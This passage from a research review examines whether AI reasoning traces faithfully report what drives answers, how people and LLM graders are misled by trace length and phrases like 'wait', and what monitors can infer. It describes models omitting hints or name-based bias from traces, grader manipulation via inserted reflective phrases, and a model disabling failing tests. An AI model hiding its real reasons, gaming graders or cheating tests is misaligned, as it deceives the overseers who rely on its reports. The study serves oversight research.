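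Job applications are a more realistic example. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates whose résumés were identical apart from names and contact details that suggested a different ethnicity or gender. Models hardly ever mention such influences in their traces. But when the researchers grouped sentences by meaning, they found that the name affected which considerations came up, such as whether the candidate was overqualified. Differences in these sentences accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions between names typical of Black women and of White men, though the statistical link was significant for only five of the eight résumés. A reader could find each reason sensible and still miss the bias, because detecting it requires comparing many traces for different names.

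### Does leaving out the hint make a trace unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the paired test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A model's computation involves many influences, and a short text can't list them all, so a trace might accurately describe some of what determined the answer but leave out the hint. They tested three ordinary models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, then repeated parts of the work with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode.

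In the three smaller models, at least 80% of the traces for switched answers failed the paired test. Zaman and Srivastava applied two other tests to these traces. In one, they replaced the whole trace with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. In the other, they trained the model to unlearn a single reasoning step, then checked whether it gave a different answer without a trace. The results varied widely by model and hint, but in some settings more than half of these traces passed one of the other tests.

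They also sampled the model repeatedly to see whether a mention would eventually appear. If *c* of *n* switched answers for a question have traces that mention the hint, the chance of finding at least one mention in a random selection of *k* is

1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With the professor's hint, this chance reached about 90% for Google's Gemma-3-4B at 16 traces, but stayed below 50% for the two small Llama models. For hints in metadata or marked with black squares, more samples made little difference in the small models. In Qwen3-32B, the chance rose with all three hints.

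Zaman and Srivastava take the increase as evidence that the traces are incomplete, and argue that it doesn't fit a model that is only occasionally faithful. But if a trace can mention the hint at all, more attempts raise the chance of at least one mention. If each trace had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 traces would contain at least one mention 89% of the time. A user who sees one trace would still see no mention of the hint 87% of the time. The contrast between hint types is more informative, because it suggests that models rarely mention some influences, however many traces are sampled.

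Their strongest evidence separates the hint's direct effect from its indirect effect through the trace. To measure the direct effect, they added the hint to the prompt but kept the trace the model had written without it. To measure the indirect effect, they removed the hint from the prompt but kept the trace the model had written with it. For example, if the model's chance of choosing the hinted option is 5% with neither the hint nor the hinted trace, 15% with only the hint and 45% with only the hinted trace, the direct effect is 10 percentage points and the indirect effect is 40.

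With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on every dataset, even though the traces didn't mention the hint. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect for metadata, which states the answer outright, and generally smaller for black squares. These results support Macar and colleagues' view that such traces can help produce the answer, rather than just justify it after the model has settled on it.

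But a trace can help produce an answer without reporting why it took the direction it did. Many traces that leave out the hint are faithful if faithfulness means that the text contributes to the answer, but they are unfaithful about the hint if it means that the text reports what determined the answer. Zaman and Srivastava accept that the paired test is a useful measure of whether a model reports a known influence. Only 36% of the hint mentions flagged by their automated judge were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. They repeated the two alternative tests on traces with no words from the hint and reached the same conclusions.

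In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, considers faithfulness in every scenario a very high bar that most safety analyses may not need. METR prefers to treat the trace as a scratchpad that helps a model remember and plan, rather than as the model's account of its reasoning. A model doesn't need a scratchpad to copy option B from a professor's hint, so traces may do worst on the paired test in the cases where the model needs them least. However, the professor's influence may be the most important omission for someone deciding whether to trust that answer.

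## Do reasoning traces lead people to accept wrong answers?

Someone who has to accept or reject an answer may have little evidence besides the trace. Reading the trace helps if they then accept more right answers or fewer wrong ones. If they accept more right answers and more wrong ones, the trace has made them more trusting but not much better at judging answers.

### An experiment on false trust

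Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited high-school graduates to judge R1's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. They chose people who had studied these subjects but would mostly be unable to solve problems this hard. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus of $0.25 for each correct judgment. There were five conditions with 25 people in each:

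- the answer alone
- the answer and R1's full trace
- the answer and a summary of the trace, written by GPT-4o mini
- the answer and a one-sided explanation, written by a model with instructions to explain why the answer was correct
- the answer and a two-sided explanation, with arguments for and against it

The main measure was false trust, the share of the answers a participant judged correct that were in fact wrong:

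False trust = wrong answers judged correct ÷ all answers judged correct

Suppose a participant accepts three of four right answers and two of four wrong ones. Two of the five accepted answers are wrong, so false trust is 40%. If the same person judged 40 answers equally well and only four were wrong, they would accept 27 of the 36 right answers and two of the four wrong ones. False trust would then be 2 in 29, or about 7%. It falls because a smaller share of the answers is wrong, even though the participant still accepts half of the wrong ones.

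More generally, if a share *w* of the answers is wrong, and a person accepts a share *a* of the right answers and *m* of the wrong ones, then

False trust = *w*·*m* ÷ (*w*·*m* + (1 − *w*)·*a*)

Someone who accepts every answer has a false trust of *w*, which is 50% in this experiment but would be 10% with a model that is right 90% of the time. The last column of the table shows false trust for such a model, calculated from the acceptance rates in the paper.

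| Shown with the answer | Judged correct | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | False trust if 10% were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 9.1% |
| Full trace | 64.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 7.4% |
| Summary of trace | 58.5% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 7.9% |
| One-sided explanation | 66.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 8.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 7.1% |

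In Palod and colleagues' results, false trust was highest when people saw only the answer, which contradicts their claim that reasoning traces increased false trust compared with showing no explanation. People accepted about 54% of the wrong answers with or without the trace, but the trace raised their acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points. In a footnote, Palod and colleagues suggest that the answer alone did worst because the participants knew too little to judge it. That is plausible, but it implies that the trace gave them some useful information.

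Only the one-sided explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers, by about four points, while the two-sided explanation lowered it by about seven. Each condition had roughly 100 judgments of wrong answers, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance, and the main text reports no significance tests. The experiment shows that traces did little to stop people from accepting wrong answers, but not that traces made them more likely to do so. Palod and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations did increase reliance on both right and wrong answers.

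Participants' opinions of the traces are a stronger sign of persuasion. After judging each answer, participants said whether the trace had helped them understand how the model reached it. They judged 86.7% of answers correct when they said the trace had helped, compared with 35.6% when they said it had not. The paper's figures imply that people who found a trace helpful accepted about 89% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones, so they could barely tell the two apart. Those who did not find it helpful accepted about 53% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones. However, participants rated helpfulness after giving their verdict, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

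Studies that report only a gain in accuracy are also hard to interpret. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions with and without a model's explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. If the explanations were mostly right, people who followed them without checking would have improved too.

### Errors planted in the trace

In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues took sound reasoning traces and edited some of them to omit a step, contradict an earlier statement or invent a detail. They also changed individual words to make the tone hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral or confident ("definitely", "obvious"). Each of 800 participants saw one image of a social situation with a short description, a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the model's verdict. Participants said whether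 the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Compared with neutral wording, confident wording made people less likely to report an error but did not change their stated trust. Surveying users only about trust would have missed this effect.

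Park and colleagues describe the first column as error detection, but its percentages are too low to be averages over flawed traces alone. They appear to include the sound traces, in which 15.5% of participants reported an error that wasn't there. Part of the drop with confident wording may therefore come from fewer false alarms. But the paper reports that the effect was strongest for omitted steps, where fewer reports mean people missed more real errors.

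Omissions were also the hardest errors to spot overall. Participants reported an error in 39.4% of traces with a missing step, compared with 69.0% of those with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail. Some participants may have thought the missing step was too obvious to state. Omissions were also the most common flaw that Park and colleagues found in unedited reasoning from six models, so people are likely to encounter the errors they most often miss.

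Participants did not generally accept wrong verdicts (those that disagreed with the benchmark's label). Their average agreement with these verdicts was between 2.1 and 2.8 out of 7, depending on the type of error in the trace, compared with 4.6 to 5.9 for right verdicts. The verdict also affected how people judged the reasoning. They spotted 82% of contradictions when the verdict was wrong but only 55% when it was right. They also reported errors in 27% of sound traces with a wrong verdict and 4% of those with a right one.

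People evidently distrust the reasoning when they dislike the conclusion. That can protect them on moral questions, where they have their own views, but it helps little on an exam problem they can't solve.

Short traces can make errors easier to find. Lim, Shin and Hong (*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, 2026) had 50 people check GPT-5's reasoning about arithmetic, factual and logic questions in six formats. The traces averaged about four steps, and some contained one planted error. With plain step-by-step reasoning, participants identified the faulty step in 95.5% of flawed traces and saw an error in only 7.7% of sound ones. When the traces set out a plan before carrying it out, the figures were 57.1% and 19.2%, although more people preferred this format overall than any other.

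Each of these percentages comes from only a few dozen judgments, but the high success rate with plain steps shows that people can find errors in a trace when the steps are few and checkable. R1's traces often run to thousands of tokens, which makes errors much harder to find.

### Longer explanations and confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether longer explanations make people more confident in an answer. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

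In the first experiment, 122 people saw the models' ordinary explanations. Their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.60, depending on the model. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, so the explanations conveyed little of the information about accuracy that those probabilities contained.

In the second experiment, the other 179 people saw explanations of three lengths, each with three levels of stated confidence. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest had a median of nine words and gave no reasons, only a statement such as "I am not sure the answer is [B]". The models had chosen their answers before writing these explanations, so length could not affect the answers' accuracy.

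Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in an answer with a short explanation than in one with no reasons, and more confident still with a long one. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, and the analysis moderately favoured no real difference. The researchers conclude that people processed the explanations shallowly and treated length as a cue to accuracy.

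The experiment can't fully separate length from content, because longer explanations offer more reasons. It also used short explanations of an answer already chosen rather than reasoning traces. But if people judge traces the same way, length could mislead them, since reasoning models usually write more when they are wrong.

A smaller study found a less simple relationship. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge 15 GPT-5 responses to critical-thinking questions. In seven of the responses, the reasoning was sound but the conclusion was wrong, so a careful reader could have noticed the mismatch. Participants rejected an estimated 25% of the wrong responses when these were short, 54% when they were medium-length and 31% when they were long.

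The advantage of medium length may not be real. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and the researchers sorted existing responses by length instead of writing three versions of each. With only seven wrong responses across three groups, one or two unusually easy questions could have produced the peak. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that people become steadily more gullible as explanations get longer.

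### Ease of reading and visible effort

People might trust a trace they can't check because it is easy to read. Readers often take that ease as a sign that a text is true, according to psychological research reviewed in *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026). The paper argues that this cue was more useful when polished writing took a lot of effort to produce, and that language models have made such writing almost effortless.

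Visible effort may work in a similar way. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) describes the "labor illusion", in which people value a service more when they can see the work behind it. A long trace shows a lot of apparent work.

The trust experiments don't directly test the first part of this account. A direct test would give people easy-to-read and hard-to-read versions of a trace, with the same reasoning and answer. *Beyond "Made with AI"* reports that 81 participants rated fluent false text 6.28 on average and true text 5.78, but the difference was not statistically significant. The participants failed to tell the two apart, but this doesn't show that fluency was the reason.

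Palod and colleagues' results are consistent with the account but don't confirm it. Participants found one-sided explanations helpful 83.0% of the time and full traces 56.5% of the time, and they accepted slightly more wrong answers with the one-sided explanations. But a one-sided explanation differs from a trace in more than readability, because it is meant to defend the answer.

There is better evidence that showing work affects what people prefer. *Worth the Wait?* kept the wording of AI answers fixed and found that showing an answer as it unfolded changed how people voted. Making them wait longer had no detectable benefit. The estimated effect of doubling the wait was between −5.4 and +1.4 percentage points. The original labor-illusion experiments also found that seeing the work mattered, but not how long people waited.

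Similarly, *Watching AI Think* (2026) found that a chatbot's visible "thinking" changed how trustworthy and empathetic it seemed in conversations about habits and feelings. We can't tell from votes and impressions like these whether people accept more wrong answers.

People may not read a reflective tone as a sign of effort. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence, and in those by Park and colleagues, people reported the most errors in hedged traces. People seem to take plain hedging as a sign of doubt rather than careful work. Neither study tested the pattern typical of reasoning models, in which "Wait, let me check" leads to a confirmation. People might find that pattern more diligent than a plain "perhaps".

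### Experts and people with time to check

In the study by Palod and colleagues, participants who said they knew the answer to a problem judged the model's answer less accurately when it came with a full trace, even though they had given their own answer first. They judged it correctly 80.0% of the time when it came with no explanation and 63.6% of the time with a full trace. For participants who said they couldn't solve the problem, the figures were 46.7% with no explanation and 58.9% with a full trace.

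The trace appears to have helped people who couldn't solve a problem and distracted those who could. But the group who could was probably small, because the problems were chosen for their difficulty and few participants are likely to have known the answers. That group's accuracy with a summary of the trace was 79.2%, almost the same as with no explanation. The groups also depend on what people said they knew, which may not match what they did know.

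Steyvers and colleagues found no clear benefit from self-rated expertise. For GPT-3.5's answers, participants who expected to get more than half of the questions on a topic right had an AUROC of 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the others, but the difference was not reliable. Participants did not have to demonstrate any expertise.

Professionals may be warier in their own field. *Between Knowledge and Care* (2026), a study of AI advice on managing type 2 diabetes, reports that physicians valued AI for education but all rejected it as a clinical authority. It argues that fluent advice is more misleading for people who lack the knowledge to detect errors. This is reasonable, but a cautious person can still miss a particular mistake.

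The effect of having time to check is even less certain, because several of these experiments were designed to prevent it. Palod and colleagues assumed that participants would not use outside tools, and planned about 20 minutes for the whole session, or at most two and a half minutes per problem. Steyvers and colleagues told people not to look up the answers to trivia questions. Park and colleagues found that detection rates stayed stable when they left out the fastest responses, so haste alone probably doesn't explain the missed errors. But taking longer to read a trace is different from working through the problem or looking up a fact.

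Even people who have time to check a trace may not do so. Lim and colleagues cite earlier research that found that explanations help only when they let people verify the answer, and that people verify only when the effort is low enough. Checking a trace of several thousand tokens may take an expert longer than solving the problem again, even if the trace contains everything needed to find an error.

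## Do automated graders reward length and reflective phrasing?

Nobody can read every answer a model produces, so developers often use another language model as a grader. The grader either scores one answer at a time or picks the better of two answers to the same question (pairwise grading). If it can't work out which answer is right, it may judge by how the text looks, as human readers sometimes do.

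A grader's preference for longer answers can distort benchmarks. Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions equally well, but one always writes longer answers. If the grader picks the longer answer in 60% of pairs, the wordier model wins 600 to 400 and appears clearly better. More questions won't help, because the grader will favour the same model on those too.

The same errors can enter training data. Developers may use a grader's verdicts to train a model to produce the preferred answers more often and the rejected ones less often. Some train a reward model for this purpose, typically a language model that outputs a single score instead of text.

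### From rewarding length to penalising padding

Researchers reported in 2023 that language models acting as graders preferred longer answers, and did so more than people did. Later work found the same preference in reward models. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) review this history in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* and add a measurement from October 2026, comparing two older graders, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, with five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

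Their length test uses 500 mathematics and science questions, each with two answers that reach the right result. One answer is clearer and more coherent, so it counts as the better one. The researchers padded the worse answer in one version of the test and the better answer in another, then checked whether the grader changed its verdict. Because a grader may also change its verdict when it sees an identical prompt twice, they calculated

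Excess = share of verdicts that change after padding − share that change on a plain repeat

If 12% of verdicts change after padding and 2% change when the grading is simply repeated, the excess is 10 percentage points. Lukassen and colleagues call a grader biased only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the excess is above 5 points.

By that standard, all five 2026 graders were biased against the better answer when it was padded, while GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding. The prompt had told every grader to ignore length. The newer graders' reaction may still be partly justified, since padding can make an answer less clear, and the better answer was better largely because it was clearer.

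Padding both better and worse answers matters because a grader that always chose the shorter answer would look very accurate if the test padded only the worse ones. Many earlier tests padded only the worse answers, so they could detect a preference for long answers but not a dislike of them.

Other recent measurements are more mixed. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that three graders preferred answers with added filler, a Claude model preferred the shorter versions, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. All of the graders usually chose the longer answer when it was more complete and the shorter one had been cut off, so a preference for length is a bias only if the extra text adds nothing.

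*Reliability without Validity* (2026) found hardly any length bias in 21 graders on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions. The largest bias was 0.010, for GPT-4o-mini. The paper warns against generalising from this result because it relies on one set of grading instructions and one way of measuring differences in length. Current graders evidently don't share a general preference for long answers, and anyone using one would need to test whether it favours longer or shorter answers.

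### "Wait" between two answers

*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether graders respond to text that merely sounds like thinking. The graders were two reasoning models, R1 and a version distilled into Llama 3.3, and three ordinary models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3. On preference tasks, the grader chose between two responses, and the researchers compared its choice with the dataset's label. On factual tasks, it had to pick the right answer from ten options.

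R1 tended to favour the second response on preference tasks. Averaged over four datasets, its accuracy was 81% when the better response came second and 70% when it came first. Wang and colleagues suspected that R1 treated the earlier text as reasoning and the later text as a conclusion because training examples usually follow that order. To test this, they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two responses. Graders then chose the second response more often, which the researchers called superficial reflection bias.

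This test covered only DeepSeek models and preference tasks. DeepSeek-V3 responded much as R1 did, although it isn't a reasoning model. Even without the phrase, it had a stronger preference for the second response: it was 89% accurate when the better response came second and 54.5% accurate when it came first. Training a model to reason therefore can't be the only cause. Wang and colleagues suggest that the DeepSeek models share training data that encourages the preference.

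*Towards Evaluting Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much the same group, extended the test to 17 graders from the DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI families and to factual tasks. The researchers inserted "wait wait", "Let me think" or a phrase about having second thoughts between two options, with the wrong option always second. Accuracy fell by 10% to 15% in the most vulnerable cases on preference tasks, and typically by 2% to 9% on factual ones. OpenAI's o1 dropped from 79% to 65% on preference tasks.

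Ordinary graders also kept their original verdict about 10% more often than reasoning graders did. That gap is harder to interpret because the graders ran at a temperature of 0.7. Some verdicts would have changed even without the phrase, and the follow-up doesn't subtract these changes. If reasoning graders give less consistent verdicts from run to run, they will look more vulnerable than they are. Random changes are a weaker explanation for the loss of accuracy, because they would also affect the score without the phrase.

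It is less clear that the graders were rewarding reflection. The phrase "wait, let me think" came between the two answers, so a reader could reasonably take the second as a correction of the first. A direct test would add reflective phrases to one answer without changing its reasoning.

One comparison in the follow-up suggests that graders don't simply reward reflective tone. The researchers added an argument for the wrong option after presenting both options. A short claim that most experts agreed with the wrong option misled graders more than a passage that described changing sides "after further reflection". On preference tasks, reasoning graders kept their original verdict 40% of the time after the short claim and 60% after the reflective passage. The researchers suggest that the self-checking in the reflective version weakened the misleading cue.

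### Three remedies

In the first study, Wang and colleagues also tried to reduce the graders' bias in three ways: warning the grader about specific biases, telling it to check its own reasoning for bias, or giving it five worked examples of unbiased judgment. They tested these on other biases, not on the inserted "wait". The table shows average accuracy across the five graders for three of those biases, on one preference dataset (Truthy-DPO) and one factual dataset (chemistry questions).

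| Bias and dataset | No remedy | Warning | Self-check | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed majority, preference | 47% | 66% | 57% | 74% |
| Claimed majority, factual | 50% | 48% | 58% | 54% |
| Claimed authority, preference | 64% | 66% | 65% | 78% |
| Claimed authority, factual | 39% | 53% | 55% | 51% |
| Right answer first, preference | 70% | 68% | 69% | 65% |
| Right answer last, preference | 74% | 74% | 78% | 69% |
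| Right answer first, factual | 50% | 52% | 52% | 45% |
| Right answer last, factual | 42% | 43% | 42% | 41% |

The remedies helped most when the prompt contained an obvious appeal to popularity or expertise. They did little to reduce position bias, the bias most closely related to the inserted phrase. The smaller differences may be noise, since each dataset had only 100 questions and R1's accuracy on the unaltered Truthy-DPO questions ranges from 63% to 74% across the paper's tables.

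The follow-up tested warnings and self-checks as defenses against the reflective phrases. They raised accuracy by 6% to 10% on the chemistry questions but did not consistently help on Truthy-DPO, where self-checking sometimes lowered reasoning graders' accuracy by 8%. Telling a grader to reflect seems to help mainly when it can check the answer.

Changing the procedure may be more reliable than changing the prompt. If a developer runs each pair through the grader in both orders and averages the results, a preference for the second position cancels out, because each answer comes second once. The effect of a "wait" between the answers should cancel out too, although neither study tested this. Lukassen and colleagues found that averaging over both orders changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points. However, *Judging the Judges* reports that a position-swapping strategy lowered three graders'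 scores by 6.5 to 11.1 points on adversarial test pairs. Swapping also can't remove a preference for length, because the same answer is longer in both orders.

### Does reasoning make a grader more robust?

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about reasoning graders in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*. They tested three small Qwen3 models (0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters) with reasoning mode on and off. The graders chose between the two responses in each pair from RewardBench, a benchmark for testing reward models, and every pair was presented in both orders.

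Reasoning raised the 4B model's accuracy by 10.5 points and used 1.82 times as much computation. Giving the non-reasoning version seven worked examples raised accuracy by only 4.5 points and used more than eight times as much. Reasoning helped most where judging was hard. Accuracy rose from 60.1% to 78.8% on difficult chat questions and from 77.1% to 96.1% on reasoning questions, but only from 95.1% to 96.1% on ordinary chat. The smallest model stayed below 50% on the difficult chat questions even when it reasoned, so reasoning isn't enough when a grader is too weak for the task.

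The researchers then tested the 4B model for bias with reasoning off and on. Turning reasoning on raised its consistency score from 83.4 to 91.3 when they swapped the order of the answers, and from 86.6 to 91.8 when the prompt claimed that most people preferred one answer. To test for length bias, they had another model pad the rejected answer, and turning reasoning on raised the score from 73.9 to 83.5.

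The length result is weaker evidence than it looks. Like many earlier tests, this one padded only the rejected answer, so it can't detect a bias against length. The paper also describes the scores as consistency in one place and accuracy in another. If they measure accuracy, the reasoning version may have scored higher because it was already the better grader without padding.

The studies by Wang and colleagues and by Jayarao and colleagues conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Jayarao and colleagues never inserted a reflective phrase. Their results mostly agree on a bias that both groups tested. When Wang and colleagues added a false claim about majority opinion to the preference tasks, R1 and its distilled version kept their verdicts more often than their non-reasoning counterparts in seven of eight comparisons. Both groups also found that reasoning was especially useful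 for questions with a checkable answer.

A grader that reasons can solve the problem itself and dismiss an irrelevant remark. A phrase such as "wait" may be harder to dismiss because it resembles the grader's own working text. In an example from the follow-up, inserting such a phrase reduced the expressions of uncertainty in a reasoning grader's trace from four to one, and its verdict switched to the wrong answer. A few examples can't establish the mechanism, but they are consistent with the idea that the model treated the phrase as a sign that checking had already happened.

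The comparisons also differ in design. Jayarao and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in a single model, which better isolates the effect of reasoning. Wang and colleagues compared separately trained models, so their results could reflect other differences in training. Running the inserted-phrase test on one model with reasoning on and off would help separate these explanations.

### Cues that the grader doesn't mention

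Developers may not be able to catch a grader's preference for style by reading its explanations of its verdicts, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) suggests. The researchers had six ordinary models compare 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of creative texts, with a false label attached to each response. For example, some labels dated a response to 1950 or 2025, and others described the author's education, age or gender.

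The researchers ran every pair twice, swapping the labels the second time, and measured how much the graders' choices shifted with the labels. If a grader picks the first response in 65% of pairs when that response is labeled "new" and in 35% when it is labeled "old", the shift is 30 points. The average shift across all labels and graders was about 18 points for factual explanations and 23 for creative texts. The graders' explanations of their choices mentioned the label about 10% of the time on the factual task and 2% on the creative one.

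These averages include verdicts that the label didn't affect, so they don't show how often a label changed a verdict without being mentioned. But on the creative texts, the date labels shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 points, so at least 71 of its 100 verdicts must have changed, and none of its explanations mentioned the date. As with hints, a mention doesn't prove that the label influenced the verdict. On the factual task, 46% of Qwen3-235B's explanations mentioned the author's ethnicity, although the label barely affected its choices.

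The prompt asked for only a brief explanation, which may account for some of the omissions. Marioriyad and colleagues also didn't test length or reflective phrasing. If a grader favored longer answers, its explanation might call the chosen answer "more thorough", which would be partly true but would still hide the bias. To detect such a bias, a developer would have to change only the feature in question and see whether the verdict changes.

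### From verdicts to training

Even a modest preference can affect training because it pushes in the same direction over thousands of examples. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 pairs of equally correct answers, and one answer in each pair contains "let me check". If the grader prefers that answer 60% of the time, 6,000 pairs reward the phrase and 4,000 penalize it. Training on these pairs teaches the model to write "let me check" without teaching it anything about correctness. If the same grader then evaluates the new model, the change will look like an improvement.

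As the phrase spreads, it says less about whether an answer is right. Let *p* be the share of right answers that contain it before training and *q* the share of wrong answers. If training adds the phrase to a share *s* of the answers that lacked it, regardless of whether they are right, then

AUROC = ½ + ½ · (1 − *s*) · (*p* − *q*)

For example, if 60% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones contain the phrase, its AUROC as a sign of a right answer is 0.65. Adding the phrase to half of the answers without it in each group raises those shares to 80% and 65%, and the AUROC falls to 0.575. Once every answer contains the phrase, the AUROC is 0.5.

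Besides ordinary graders, Lukassen and colleagues tested eight models that return a probability for each answer instead of writing an explanation. With cues such as an emotional tone or a fake citation, the typical model kept its verdict but moved its probability by more than 10 percentage points on 19% to 24% of prompts. The researchers point out that these shifts could affect training if a developer uses the probability as a reward, though they did not train a model this way.

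Each step is plausible, but none of these grader studies follows the whole sequence, in which a grader's biased verdicts change how a model writes and that change weakens the signal of correctness. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* showed that a reward can shorten traces, but its reward was designed to penalise length and reflective words rather than coming from a grader with an unintended preference.

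The loop could also push towards shorter text, given how the 2026 graders scored padding. It may affect answers more than reasoning traces, because the graders in these studies judged answers. R1-Zero's traces grew longer and more reflective without a grader favoring that style. A grader's bias would shape traces directly if the grader read them during training, or indirectly if habits learned in the answers carried over.

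## What can monitors and deployers infer from a trace?

A company that builds a product on a reasoning model (a deployer) may read traces to judge whether an answer is right or whether the model is misbehaving, for example by cheating on a coding task.

Length and reflective tone can help a monitor spot wrong answers, because both are somewhat related to errors. They are of little help in detecting misbehavior. A model that switches off a failing test may write about it briefly or at length, calmly or hesitantly, so a monitor has to understand what the text says.

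Misconduct is also much rarer than error, which makes a weak signal almost useless. Suppose one run in 10,000 involves misconduct, and a monitor flags 90% of those runs and 1% of the rest. In a million runs, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 9,999, so fewer than one in 100 flagged runs involves misconduct.

### Ordering a review queue

Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 1,000 are wrong, and the deployer can check only 2,000. The deployer checks the 2,000 answers with the longest traces and finds 500 errors. Of the checked answers, 25% are wrong, compared with 6.25% of the other 8,000. Checking 2,000 answers at random would have found about 200 errors, so selecting by length lets reviewers find two and a half times as many.

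The remaining answers still contain the other 500 errors, so a customer who receives one of them has a 1 in 16 chance of getting a wrong answer. A long trace doesn't prove that an answer is wrong, since three-quarters of the flagged answers are right. The example is fairly realistic because its flag picks out half of the wrong answers and a sixth of the right ones. That gives an AUROC of 0.67, which is close to the AUROC for length in several of the models that Devic and colleagues tested.

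How many answers to review depends on how much an error costs compared with a check. One in four flagged answers contains an error, compared with one in 16 of the others. If an error that reaches a customer costs ten times as much as a check, only the flagged answers are worth checking. If it costs 20 times as much, every answer is worth checking, and length only determines which to check first. This assumes that reviewers catch the errors in the answers they check, which they may not do if they read only the trace.

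### Calibration and drift

A deployer can't tell from a trace's length alone, say 8,000 tokens, how likely the answer is to be wrong. To estimate that probability, the deployer has to calibrate length against errors by checking a random sample of the model's answers, grouping them by trace length, recording the share of errors in each group, and testing those shares on new answers. Small samples give rough estimates. If 50 of the 200 answers in a group are wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 19% to 31%.

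The deployer needs to calibrate separately for each model and task, as the attempt to apply Gemma-3's scoring rule to Olmo-3 showed. Some products offer a setting for how much reasoning a model does, and changing it also changes the length of the model's traces.

Retraining can make a calibration obsolete. Suppose a cut-off of 6,000 tokens flags the longest 2,000 of 10,000 answers, and a quarter of those flagged are wrong. The developer then penalises length in training, and most traces shrink by half. The same cut-off might now flag only 200 answers, and the deployer could mistake the drop for an improvement in accuracy. Flagging the longest 20% would still yield 2,000 answers, but a different share of them might be wrong, because the penalty may have removed the abandoned attempts that made length informative.

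Commercial models also change in this way. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI's flagship model writes substantially shorter traces than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the same medium setting, and that more of them are empty or nearly empty. A length cut-off chosen for Sol would flag fewer of Astra's answers even if the two models were equally accurate. Deployers can also cause this problem by fine-tuning a reasoning model on ordinary questions and answers, which can make it stop writing proper traces while its answers remain plausible.

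The deployer has to keep checking a random sample of unflagged answers to notice drift. Reviewers who see only the longest traces would not notice if the error rate among answers with shorter traces doubled.

### Other signals of correctness

The main alternatives to surface features differ in what they require and how they fail.

| Signal | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Execution or formal proof | A runnable answer with tests, or a proof in a language that a program can check | Incomplete tests, a badly translated problem, most open-ended questions |
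| Agreement among samples | Several attempts in a form that allows comparison | Mistakes that the model makes repeatedly |
| Stated confidence | A request for a confidence score | Coarse scores, and hard tasks where accuracy is low |
| Activation probe | Access to the model's internal workings and labelled examples | New kinds of task, and any property that the probe didn't learn to detect |

Where possible, running the code or checking a formal proof gives the best evidence, because it tests the answer itself. Both methods still depend on someone choosing the right tests or formal statement. A sorting program may pass every test and still fail on negative numbers if no test includes them. A proof checker can confirm that each step follows, but not that the formal statement matches what the user intended.

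Agreement among samples shows whether an answer is repeatable, but a repeatable answer can be wrong. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, taking more samples makes the wrong answer more likely to win a majority vote. A misleading hint in the prompt can also affect every sample in the same way. Ten samples take roughly ten times as much compute as one.

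A model's stated confidence is easy to collect. Devic and colleagues' results suggest that a deployer who can't check answers by running or proving them could combine stated confidence with trace length to decide which answers to review first.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes each token. It can detect information that the model hasn't written down, but its output depends on what researchers trained it to predict.

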